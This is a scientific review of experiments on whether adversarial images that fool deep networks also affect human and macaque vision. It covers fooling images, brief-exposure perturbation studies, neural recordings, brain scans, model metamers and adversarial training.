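Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that rates how closely networks match the brain, has this weakness. One of its studies compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape, but Brain-Score averages the results, so the score does not show how the two compare. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to give more weight to controlled experiments, which change one feature at a time. Networks often do badly in these. In one test of how similar people find unfamiliar solid shapes, the best network matched human judgments 64% of the time, where chance was 50%, while a model of a different kind reached 87%.

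In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Bowers and colleagues argue that many celebrated similarities between people and networks do not meet the standard of severe testing. Under this standard, which comes from the philosophy of statistics, a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The argument from adversarial images has to meet the same standard. If an attack transfers only 20% of the time between similar networks, showing its images to people is not a severe test of a difference, because people would probably resist them even if their vision worked like the networks'.

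Published replies mostly accept the discrepancies but dispute the remedy. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the mismatch is growing. They used an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, covering about a quarter of ImageNet. People looked at a hare's head, for instance, while a vision transformer relied on the grass around it. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the features important to them began to match people's less closely.

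Linsley and Serre blame the training data and the goals of training. They read Bowers and colleagues as blaming the networks' architecture instead. When Linsley and Serre included the human marks in training, the features important to the networks became significantly closer to those important to people. This suggests that a network's failures may reflect what it has learned more than what it can learn. It does not show that such training would remove adversarial failures, and people learn what a hare looks like without marked pictures.

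Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that deep learning models often miss what earlier research discovered about perception. They would keep the models and change the tasks to reflect the problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding a scene or preparing a skilled movement.

Wichmann and Geirhos call deep networks promising but "not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. They also warn against judging all networks by a few. At a vision science conference in 2022, 13 abstracts mentioned AlexNet, by then a decade old, and only 5 mentioned transformers. A failure by AlexNet may be due to its particular design and training, so it doesn't show that other networks would fail in the same way.

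In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will play an important part in modelling human vision. They disagree with their critics about what models are for, how to judge a match between networks and people, and how much other kinds of model can contribute.

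## Experiments on what people see in adversarial images

Researchers have tested in two ways whether people make the same mistakes as networks. Some ask people to choose labels for images that fooled a network. Others measure whether a perturbation shifts people's answers in the same direction as a network's. Both have found more agreement than chance would produce, but researchers dispute how much there is and what causes it.

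### Guessing the machine's answer

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called some of their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each image. They ran eight experiments on 1,800 people online. The images came from four earlier papers on attacks, none of which had taken human vision into account.

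The table combines their results with the mean agreement in each experiment, which Dujmović and colleagues later calculated from the published data.

| Experiment | Images | Answers offered | People above chance | Mean agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | The same 48 | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
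| 3a | The same 48 | All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | The same 48 | All 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 8 fooling images like television static | All 8 images, for a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 100 digits altered by JSMA | Nine digits, without the original one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a LaVAN patch | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
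| 7 | 106 3D objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In Experiment 1, a participant could prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are that colour. In Experiment 2, Zhou and Firestone therefore used the network's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement with the network fell but stayed above chance, and they concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images. In Experiment 3b, they left out the story about the machine and asked "What is this?", and the results barely changed.

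The last three experiments used images that still show a recognisable object, but left that object out of the answer choices. Someone who looks at an altered 4 and can't answer "4" has to say what else it looks like. These results therefore don't mean that people mistook the 4 for another digit. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice, and they did not test perturbations of that kind.

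Zhou and Firestone doubt that participants recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog, but a classifier cannot make this distinction because it can only choose from a list of labels. They suggest that many fooling images look like bagels or pinwheels to people without appearing to be them.

### Two measures of the same answers

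About 90% of the participants in Experiments 3a and 3b scored above chance, though on average they agreed with the machine on only about 10% of the images. Each participant chose one of 48 labels for each of 48 images, so someone guessing would match the machine on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one.

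Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would score on this measure. The probability that a guesser gets exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches, 37.2% for one, and 26.4% for two or more. The measure would therefore count 26.4% + 37.2%/2, or about 45%, of blindfolded people as agreeing with the machine.

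Far more than 45% of the real participants scored above chance, so they were not just guessing. But the measure hardly distinguishes weak agreement from strong agreement. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each image, about 98% of them would count as above chance. The average participant in Experiment 3a matched the machine on 4.9 of 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on half the images.

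The journal *eLife* published the peer reviews of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, with their replies. Firestone is the only reviewer named, and one reviewer writes as an author of the 2019 study. This reviewer defends the original measure by comparing it to a test of a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, however little each of them lost. The reviewer argues that the 2019 results likewise refute the claim that the images are totally unrecognisable, and adds that Nguyen had since agreed that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

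Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen's group claimed only that fooling images can be unrecognisable, not that they all are. They also note that Zhou and Firestone wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" and opened their paper by asking whether the human mind resembles these machines. The original measure is enough to answer the claim about unrecognisable images, but the question about resemblance depends on how strong the agreement is.

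Agreement was also very uneven. One image in Experiment 3 plainly looked like a chain-link fence, which was the network's label, and another had the repeating rectangles of a computer keyboard. But on 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. The reviewer objected that most images were still above chance, and that 41 of 48 were in the easier Experiment 1. When labels were ranked by how often people chose them, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average, while a random label would come about 24th. For at least three-quarters of the images, people's most common answer differed from the network's label.

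### Five experiments with other labels and images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. They suspected that participants were guessing from superficial features such as colour, and that randomly chosen alternatives made this easy.

The first experiment used ten of the 48 fooling images, with four labels to choose from for each. One group saw the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. For the other group, the three alternatives shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the alternatives for a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen from all 1,000 ImageNet labels with more than 99% confidence.

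The reviewer called the choice of alternatives a form of "double-dipping", because the experimenters had picked labels by eye that would appeal to other people. Dujmović and colleagues accepted this danger and did not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. The drop in agreement still shows that people could not single out one category from the features that were enough for the network.

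For the second experiment, the experimenters asked 100 people which of five fooling images looked most and least like each of ten categories. New participants then saw either the best or the worst images, with random alternatives. Their agreement with the network was far above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", agreement was 75% for the image in the first experiment and about 17% for a different image in the second. The experimenters had picked the images themselves for an earlier draft, and they added the poll after reviewers questioned this.

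Such a large drop makes it unlikely that the network represents tile roofs the way people do. However, the images were extreme by design, so the result doesn't show how recognisable a typical fooling image is. The reviewer pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had expected attacks to produce both decipherable and undecipherable images.

The third experiment compared fooling images made for ImageNet networks with ones made for MNIST networks, using both patterned and static-like images. Participants chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement. Agreement was about 26% for ImageNet images, 13.5% for patterned MNIST images and 10.4% for static-like MNIST images. The 13.5% is statistically above chance, which the reviewer took as evidence that people could interpret the images. Dujmović and colleagues attribute most of it to a habit of answering "0" or "1", which together made up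 almost a third of the responses.

In an earlier version of this work, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) also asked participants how confident they were. Participants' ratings were far below the network's 99.6% for all three kinds of image tested. Agreement on individual patterned ImageNet images ranged from 5% to 59%, so an average hides large differences between images.

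In the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made static-like images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images with five photographs of, say, a robin, and had to pick the image that the network classified as a robin. They did no better than chance overall, and no single image gave a result significantly above chance. Zhou and Firestone's participants had succeeded at a similar task, but with static-like images made by an evolutionary algorithm, some of which have a faint object near the centre.

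The reviewer accepted this result and called the experiment the most interesting part of the paper, but suggested that limited visual acuity could explain the result. The reviewers together also asked whether ResNet-18 could identify the images made for AlexNet. If it could not, people's failure to identify them would be weak evidence about how human vision differs from a network's.

Dujmović and colleagues addressed that question in their fifth experiment. From 10,000 evolved images, they selected 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, and removed any that looked like the labelled object. When the alternative labels were random, people again agreed with the networks well above chance. To find competing labels, the experimenters asked 20 other people what each image looked like and chose ImageNet categories to match. With these labels as the alternatives, agreement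 fell to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

These images have the required high transfer between networks, but people agreed with the networks no more than in the first experiment. That is better evidence of a difference between people and networks than the earlier experiments provide. However, the competing labels came from people's own descriptions, so they were bound to attract people's answers. Dujmović and colleagues also report that a random network and a random person agreed only about 10% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with their other statistics, which imply an average only a few percentage points below 25%.

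### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues perturbed ordinary photographs, which have a correct label, unlike fooling images, and tested whether people would make the mistakes that the perturbations were meant to cause. They used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. To make the perturbations more likely to work on people, they attacked ten networks at once and put a layer in front of each that imitates the retina by blurring the image more towards its edges. The perturbations could change a pixel's brightness by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice.

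The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flickering black and white patterns that interrupt the brain's further processing of the image. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph, for example as "cat" or "dog".

Any perturbation could cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped noise has the same amount and texture but no longer lines up with the object. They tested both versions on two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations. The upright ones succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

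People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. The effect was modest, and not everyone showed it:

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, participants saw an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation limit was slightly larger, at 40 steps. If the perturbation had only degraded the image, participants would have chosen "dog" half the time. They chose the attacker's class more often than that for all three pairs, and the effect was largest for spiders and snakes. It was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

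This condition is the strongest part of the experiment, because general damage to the picture cannot explain why participants preferred one particular wrong answer. It doesn't establish that anyone saw a dog, since a participant who saw an airplane with a furry texture would also have had a reason to press "dog".

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) revisited the question with smaller perturbations and no time limit. They state in their note on the data that their first experiment is the 2018 one, with the same 38 participants. It is therefore not a replication. They report that error rates differed by 4 to 9 percentage points between upright and upside-down perturbations.

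They also tested whether the 2018 perturbations worked partly by hiding important details. When 50 new people classified the cats and dogs with unlimited time, they made mistakes on 13.5% of the images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the original effect may therefore come from hidden details. The result supports Elsayed and colleagues' assumption that people with enough time would generally still see the right animal, though they did not for every picture.

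Three new experiments had 389, 396 and 389 participants. In each trial, participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, with changes limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on the screen until they answered. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them based on the object alone.

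- Experiment 2 compared two versions of, say, a cat, one perturbed to make networks more confident in "cat" and the other to make them less confident. People preferred the first by 3 to 5 percentage points more than the 50% expected from guessing.
- Experiment 3 used a photograph of something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
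- Experiment 4 perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked for the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like in others. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In Experiment 2, people might have preferred the sharper cat. In Experiment 3, the two perturbations might not have been equally visible. Experiment 4 deals with both problems, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question. But its questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

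At the smallest limit, 2 steps, participants in Experiment 4 chose the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used in the attack chose it on 85.3%. If each participant's 96 real trials were spread evenly over the four limits, the 2-point bias changed about half an answer out of 24 per person at this limit. Researchers can detect such a small effect only by combining thousands of answers.

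*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. In a separate test with single pictures, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. Nobody mistook a vase for a cat, so the results don't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture.

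### How the results fit together

A viewer can find one of two pictures slightly more cat-like and still see the same object in both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a vase gives a viewer 10 units of evidence for "vase", that a perturbation adds 0.1 units for "cat", and that each impression varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer will almost always answer "vase" when asked what the perturbed picture shows, because 10 is much larger than 0.1. When asked which of the two versions is more cat-like, the viewer compares 0.1 with 0 and picks the perturbed one about 53% of the time. In a network, the same perturbation might add 12 units for "cat", which would also change the network's label for the picture from "vase" to "cat".

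The studies of fooling images differ mainly in the answers people could choose from. Zhou and Firestone found that people can often tell that a pattern looks more like a volcano than like a random object, but Dujmović and colleagues found that they cannot pick "volcano" from several objects that share its most obvious feature. Noise that an attack builds directly from a gradient can mean nothing to people. These results don't contradict the small biases found for perturbed photographs, because the images and the questions were different.

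A forced choice can also make people look more certain than they are. The test interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) has a button for each class and one marked "Cannot tell". Without this option, an experimenter cannot distinguish recognition from a lucky guess once a perturbation has destroyed most of the picture. The button would be particularly useful for fooling images, where "none of these" is often the natural answer.

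Researchers still disagree about what the shared sensitivity means. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Dujmović and colleagues accept that superficial features play some part in human vision, but stress how small the effect was in the 2018 experiment. People's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points, while the networks gave wrong answers with high confidence. The experiments support both claims, and a good model of human vision would have to reproduce both the sensitivity and its small size.

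### Which networks' perturbations move people most

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks and vision transformers. Both were trained on the same photographs and were about 86% accurate on ImageNet. In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for transformers, a difference that could be due to chance.

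The result was clearer when 396 people compared two versions of a photograph directly. Different kinds of network had perturbed the two versions towards the same class, with a limit of 16 steps, and people had to choose which looked more like that class. The class was "cat", "dog", "bird" or "bottle", with about 100 people for each. People chose the transformers' version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, often along outlines already in the photograph, and people's choices correlated weakly with this difference.

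People preferred the transformers' pictures even though convolutional networks are designed more like the visual cortex, so that resemblance can't be the main reason why perturbations transfer to people. The preference may simply be due to more visible edges in the transformers' perturbations, which give people more to base a choice on when neither picture shows the object they are asked about. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the simulated retina was important, but the later study found no reliably strong benefit from it.

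Images made to fool adversarially trained networks can have a larger effect on people. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images made to fool ordinary networks had misled people only when time was short, while those made to fool these robust networks can mislead people even when they have extra time. Their examples are tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, in which the attack sometimes removes the evidence for the original class. The larger effect suggests that robust networks depend more on features that people use, but not that they classify pictures as people do.

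Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that stronger claim in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers) and searched the latent space of a GAN for pictures that two of them confidently labeled differently. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and recruited 60 people. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two labels without a time limit.

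On pictures designed to make two of the networks disagree, each of the four networks predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four networks had to be close to 50%, because a person who agrees with one network in a pair disagrees with the other. But a network with humanlike categories could have scored far above the others, and none did.

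This built-in limit doesn't apply when a network is tested on pictures designed to make two other networks disagree. On those pictures, all four networks predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than other people did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their choices matched participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The search had selected pictures on which robust networks disagree, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

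## Evidence from neurons and from images built with models

An experimenter can attack an animal's visual system by using a substitute model. The experimenter shows the animal many pictures, records how its neurons respond, and trains a network to predict those responses. The experimenter then uses an ordinary gradient attack on the network to find a change to a new picture that should alter the neurons' responses in a chosen way. The attack has transferred from the network to the brain if the animal's neurons respond as predicted when it sees the changed picture.

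### Making human faces look like monkeys to a monkey

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, used this method on neurons that respond to faces. They fitted a ResNet-101 to 22 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of one macaque. On new pictures, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the real responses. They then altered 40 photographs of human faces in many small steps to minimise

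‖M(x) − P‖² + a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels

where M(x) is the predicted response of the 22 neurons to picture x, and P is their average measured response to 300 monkey faces.

To test how the altered images affected the neurons, Yuan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish human from monkey faces using only the neural responses. These classifiers labeled 2.6% of unaltered human faces as monkeys, compared with 32% of the most strongly perturbed ones. The same perturbed images succeeded 35% and 38% of the time on neurons from two other macaques, although the model had used no data from either. Attacking the ResNet without the neural data never worked on the first macaque's neurons, and blending in a real monkey face worked 7% of the time.

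The images also changed behaviour. Two macaques had learned to sort faces on a touchscreen. One labelled 56% of the strongest images "monkey" and the other 46%, compared with about 5% of unaltered human faces. Yuan and colleagues also tested 40 people, who saw each image for a full second. Only four people saw the strongest images, and they labelled 24% of these "monkey". People mislabelled about 3% of unaltered human faces this way.

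One macaque then went through a kind of adversarial training. For a month it received a reward for giving perturbed faces their original labels, and its error rate on new perturbed faces fell from 48% to 10%. It may have learned either to see the faces correctly or to recognise this type of perturbation, as networks do when labels leak.

The perturbations were far larger than those that fool ordinary networks. The 2020 paper reports a mean squared error of 100 for the strongest ones, a typical change of 10 brightness steps. A later revision, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, uses errors of 200 to 800, or 14 to 28 steps. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes all of Yuan's perturbations as clearly visible, and the sizes it quotes match the revised range.

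The revision is also more cautious about the method, reporting that its images were less successful than the model predicted and did not always work better than blending the picture with one from the target class. It concludes that networks and primate vision are further apart than earlier studies suggested.

### How far a small change can move a neuron

Guo and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and asked how strongly individual recording sites in IT respond to them. A site is the tip of one electrode, which picks up the combined activity of neighbouring neurons. For site i, picture x and a limit ε on the perturbation's ℓ2 length, they define sensitivity as the largest change in response that any permitted perturbation can cause:

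sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|

They average this over many pictures and divide by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered pictures. This allows comparison between neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, and network units, whose outputs have no natural scale. If a site's responses to unaltered pictures have a standard deviation of 20 spikes per second, and the worst perturbation changes its response by 30 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5. A network unit with a standard deviation of 0.4 and an average change of 4 has a sensitivity of 10.

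The experiment covered 21 sites in one macaque over six days. After each day's recording, Guo and colleagues retrained their model on the macaque's responses, including those to that day's perturbed pictures, and used it to design the next day's attack. At the smallest limit, ε = 1, the effect on the neurons grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the sixth.

In a standard ResNet-50, the worst perturbations moved the units by more than ten times their normal variation. Sites in macaque IT were about ten times less sensitive, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. Guo and colleagues had full access to the networks but could attack the macaque neurons only through an imperfect model, so their measurements can only underestimate the neurons' sensitivity.

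A perturbation of length 1 is tiny. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes the values by a root mean square of about two-thirds of a brightness step. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical. At this perturbation size, the participants were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Slightly larger changes could reverse a site's preferences. One site normally responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a perturbed picture of a dog could make it respond as strongly as a gauge did. The average length of the change needed for such a reversal was between 2.5 and 4 (the paper gives both figures). With changes of length 10, pictures from the least preferred classes produced 310 spikes per second on average, more than the 216 that the most preferred classes normally produced.

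### Sensitive neurons and the whole observer

Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems so robust when its basic units are so sensitive. They suggest that primates may be easier to fool than people think, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of neurons in IT or in a later brain area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox, because one would arise only if IT coded objects sparsely, with a few neurons determining what the animal saw. They assume that the macaque still recognised the dog, which nobody tested. If it did, the experiment shows that the code is not sparse. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust observer.

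To see why, suppose an observer averages the outputs of 100 neurons and answers "dog" if the average is above zero. For one picture, the average is 0.2. An attack that lowers one neuron's output by 5 lowers the average by only 0.05, so the observer still answers "dog" even though that neuron is very sensitive. An attack that lowers every neuron's output by only 0.3 changes the answer, because the average falls to −0.1.

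The objection limits what Guo's result can show about perception. It also applies to the networks, since the sensitivity of a single unit does not determine a network's label. But it does not undermine the measurements, which rule out one simple explanation of human robustness: that tiny perturbations never reach the higher visual areas.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, a later study from the same laboratory, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three macaques. For each picture, they searched for a perturbation that would push the group's activity in a chosen direction, for instance by raising activity at one site and leaving the others unchanged. Activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about two and a half times the unintended change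 in other directions. According to their model, no fixed perturbation added to every picture would have any net effect, so the universal perturbations that fool networks would have no counterpart here.

The researchers could barely see these changes, and they suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. That would explain how neurons' responses can change so easily while perception stays stable. However, they did not test what the macaques or people saw, and ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT.

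### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity in people without surgery, but each measurement combines the activity of very many neurons. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people as they looked at 48 pictures of faces and objects. Each picture appeared in four versions: clean, with random noise, and with perturbations from each of two white-box attacks that made a network label it "gibbon". The participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both faces or both objects.

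Their accuracy was 97.5% on clean pictures and between 96.6% and 99.2% on the others, with no significant differences. This was a weak test, because someone who saw a trace of gibbon in a human face would still have classified it as a face.

Han and colleagues compared brains with the network by calculating how different the responses to each pair of pictures were, which gives a 48 by 48 table for each brain area and each network layer. In several visual areas, the tables for the two white-box attacks had a small but significant correlation with the network's table for clean pictures, while the tables for random noise did not. They conclude that the visual cortex may represent adversarial perturbations differently from random noise, without any effect on what people report. The evidence is weak, because the scans were noisy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and because the brain's responses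 to clean pictures did not match the network's responses to the same pictures, though one would expect to find that match first.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, used existing brain scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs. They fitted 14 ordinary networks, and several adversarially trained ones, to activity in brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The ordinary networks predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well. But perturbations of ℓ2 length 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot test, drastically changed these networks' predictions, and a perturbation that disrupted one network had little effect on the others. At most one of the ordinary networks can therefore correctly predict which small changes affect the brain's responses.

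The adversarially trained networks were more stable, and their perturbations transferred better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty used these networks to raise the predicted response of the face area, the pictures became more face-like. Perturbations meant to lower the scene area's response blurred or erased parts of the scene. Ordinary networks produced no such visible changes.

McNeal and Ratan Murty call the robust networks' perturbations "brain-like" because they fit what each brain area is known to respond to most strongly. They did not scan anyone viewing the perturbed pictures, so these are still predictions about the brain. The comparison was also uneven because they fixed the size of the effect and let the size of the perturbation vary. The robust networks needed much larger perturbations, which are more likely to show something recognisable.

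### Three kinds of image built from models

Researchers can also use networks to build pictures for people to judge, without recording from any neurons. The table compares three kinds.

| Kind of image | How the models respond | What people's answers test |
|---|---|---|
| Metamer | One model responds almost exactly as it does to a certain photograph | Whether people also disregard the differences that the model disregards |
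| Controversial stimulus | Two models give it different labels | Which of the two models is closer to people |
| Image from a robust model | An adversarially trained model changes its label after a limited perturbation | Whether the same change affects people |

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different physical make-up that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced the same activity at one stage of the network as a natural photograph. All later stages then match too, including the label. Replacing the photograph with its metamer greatly changes the picture but hardly changes the network's response, which is the reverse of what an adversarial perturbation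 does.

Feather and colleagues tested metamers from ten networks on two groups of about 20 people, with five networks per group. Participants sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Metamers from a network's early stages were easy to recognise. Those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them was close to the 6% expected from guessing.

Metamers are stronger evidence of a difference between networks and human vision than ordinary fooling images are. When a network classifies static as a robin, its internal activity might still distinguish the static from a real robin, even if none of its output labels can reflect that. With a metamer, the stages after the matched one cannot make this distinction, because activity at the matched stage is almost identical for the noise and the photograph.

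*Controversial stimuli* (2019), by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, proposes a fairer way to compare models. The experimenter again starts from noise, but adjusts it until two networks give it different labels. People cannot agree with both, so their answers must count against at least one of the networks. The experimenter doesn't need to decide beforehand what the picture shows, which is useful when it has no correct label. The test also avoids a problem with ordinary adversarial images, which an attacker chooses to make one particular system fail.

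The lion-or-race-car pictures of Reznik and colleagues are of this kind. None of four robust networks predicted people's choices on them well, which illustrates a limit of the method. Comparing two networks can show which one matches people more closely, but even that network may match them poorly.

### Images that change what people report

The third kind has had the largest effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed photographs of animals using four ResNet-50s, one standard and three with different amounts of adversarial training. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "crab" or "insect". The perturbations had ℓ2 norms of up to 30, and random changes of that size do not affect people's answers.

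Perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people. At the largest size, perturbations from a network trained at a limit of 3 stopped people from naming the original animal in about 90% of answers. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal at the same perturbation size had no effect. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the errors were not due to rushed viewing.

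As a control, Gaziv and colleagues also showed each network's images to a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The standard network's perturbations fooled the second standard network very often but hardly ever fooled people. Because these images transfer between similar networks, people's resistance to them is good evidence that human vision differs from a standard ResNet-50.

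The successful perturbations were too large to refute the crocodile conjecture. A length of 30 is a typical change of about 20 brightness steps, and nearly eight times the greatest length possible in Wichmann and Geirhos's banana example. Guo and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, had already pointed out that above a length of about 20, an attacker can change people's answers simply by pasting in another object. Some of the altered pictures may really show the new animal, in which case the participants were right.

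Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for pictures on which people disagree with each other. They used a diffusion model to generate natural-looking handwritten digits that one classifier placed on the boundary between two classes, or that two classifiers labelled differently. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits.

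Wei and colleagues then trained the classifiers on the whole group's answers, which raised accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 more. They also made new pictures for particular pairs of people, intending one person to see, say, a 3 and the other a 7. Across 18 pairs, the share of pictures that split the two people between the intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the original set. Among those pictures, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points. People evidently differ in stable ways in how they read ambiguous digits, and a model can learn a little about those differences. But the pictures had no clear original class, so they don't show that anyone can be fooled about an unambiguous digit.

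### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes a network better at predicting which small image changes matter to primates. Before their main experiment, Guo and colleagues compared networks on how similar their activity was to that of inferior temporal (IT) cortex, how well they predicted its responses, and how well their perturbations transferred to it. The same layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did best on all three.

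In the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from the network trained at a limit of 3 affected people more than those from a network trained at a limit of 1. Raising the limit to 10 did not further improve the match with people, and the perturbations had to be larger to have the same effect.

Even in the best match, people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the robust network's twin did to make as many errors. The model in the 2025 experiment on groups of neurons was also only partly accurate. It ranked the possible directions of change fairly well but overestimated how much the neurons' responses would change.

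Imperfect fitting alone can produce a large overestimate, so this one does not necessarily mean that the network works differently from the brain. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the procedure on a simulated macaque whose "neurons" were units from their own network. Even with as many pictures as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted.

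Metamers are harder to explain in this way, because making them involves no fitting to a brain. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier for people to recognise. But in every network they tested, metamers from the late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and the metamers they recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. Much of what a network discards is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task. Networks that resisted adversarial attacks better also did not necessarily have more recognisable metamers, so a network can become more robust to small changes and still respond identically to pictures that look nothing alike to people.
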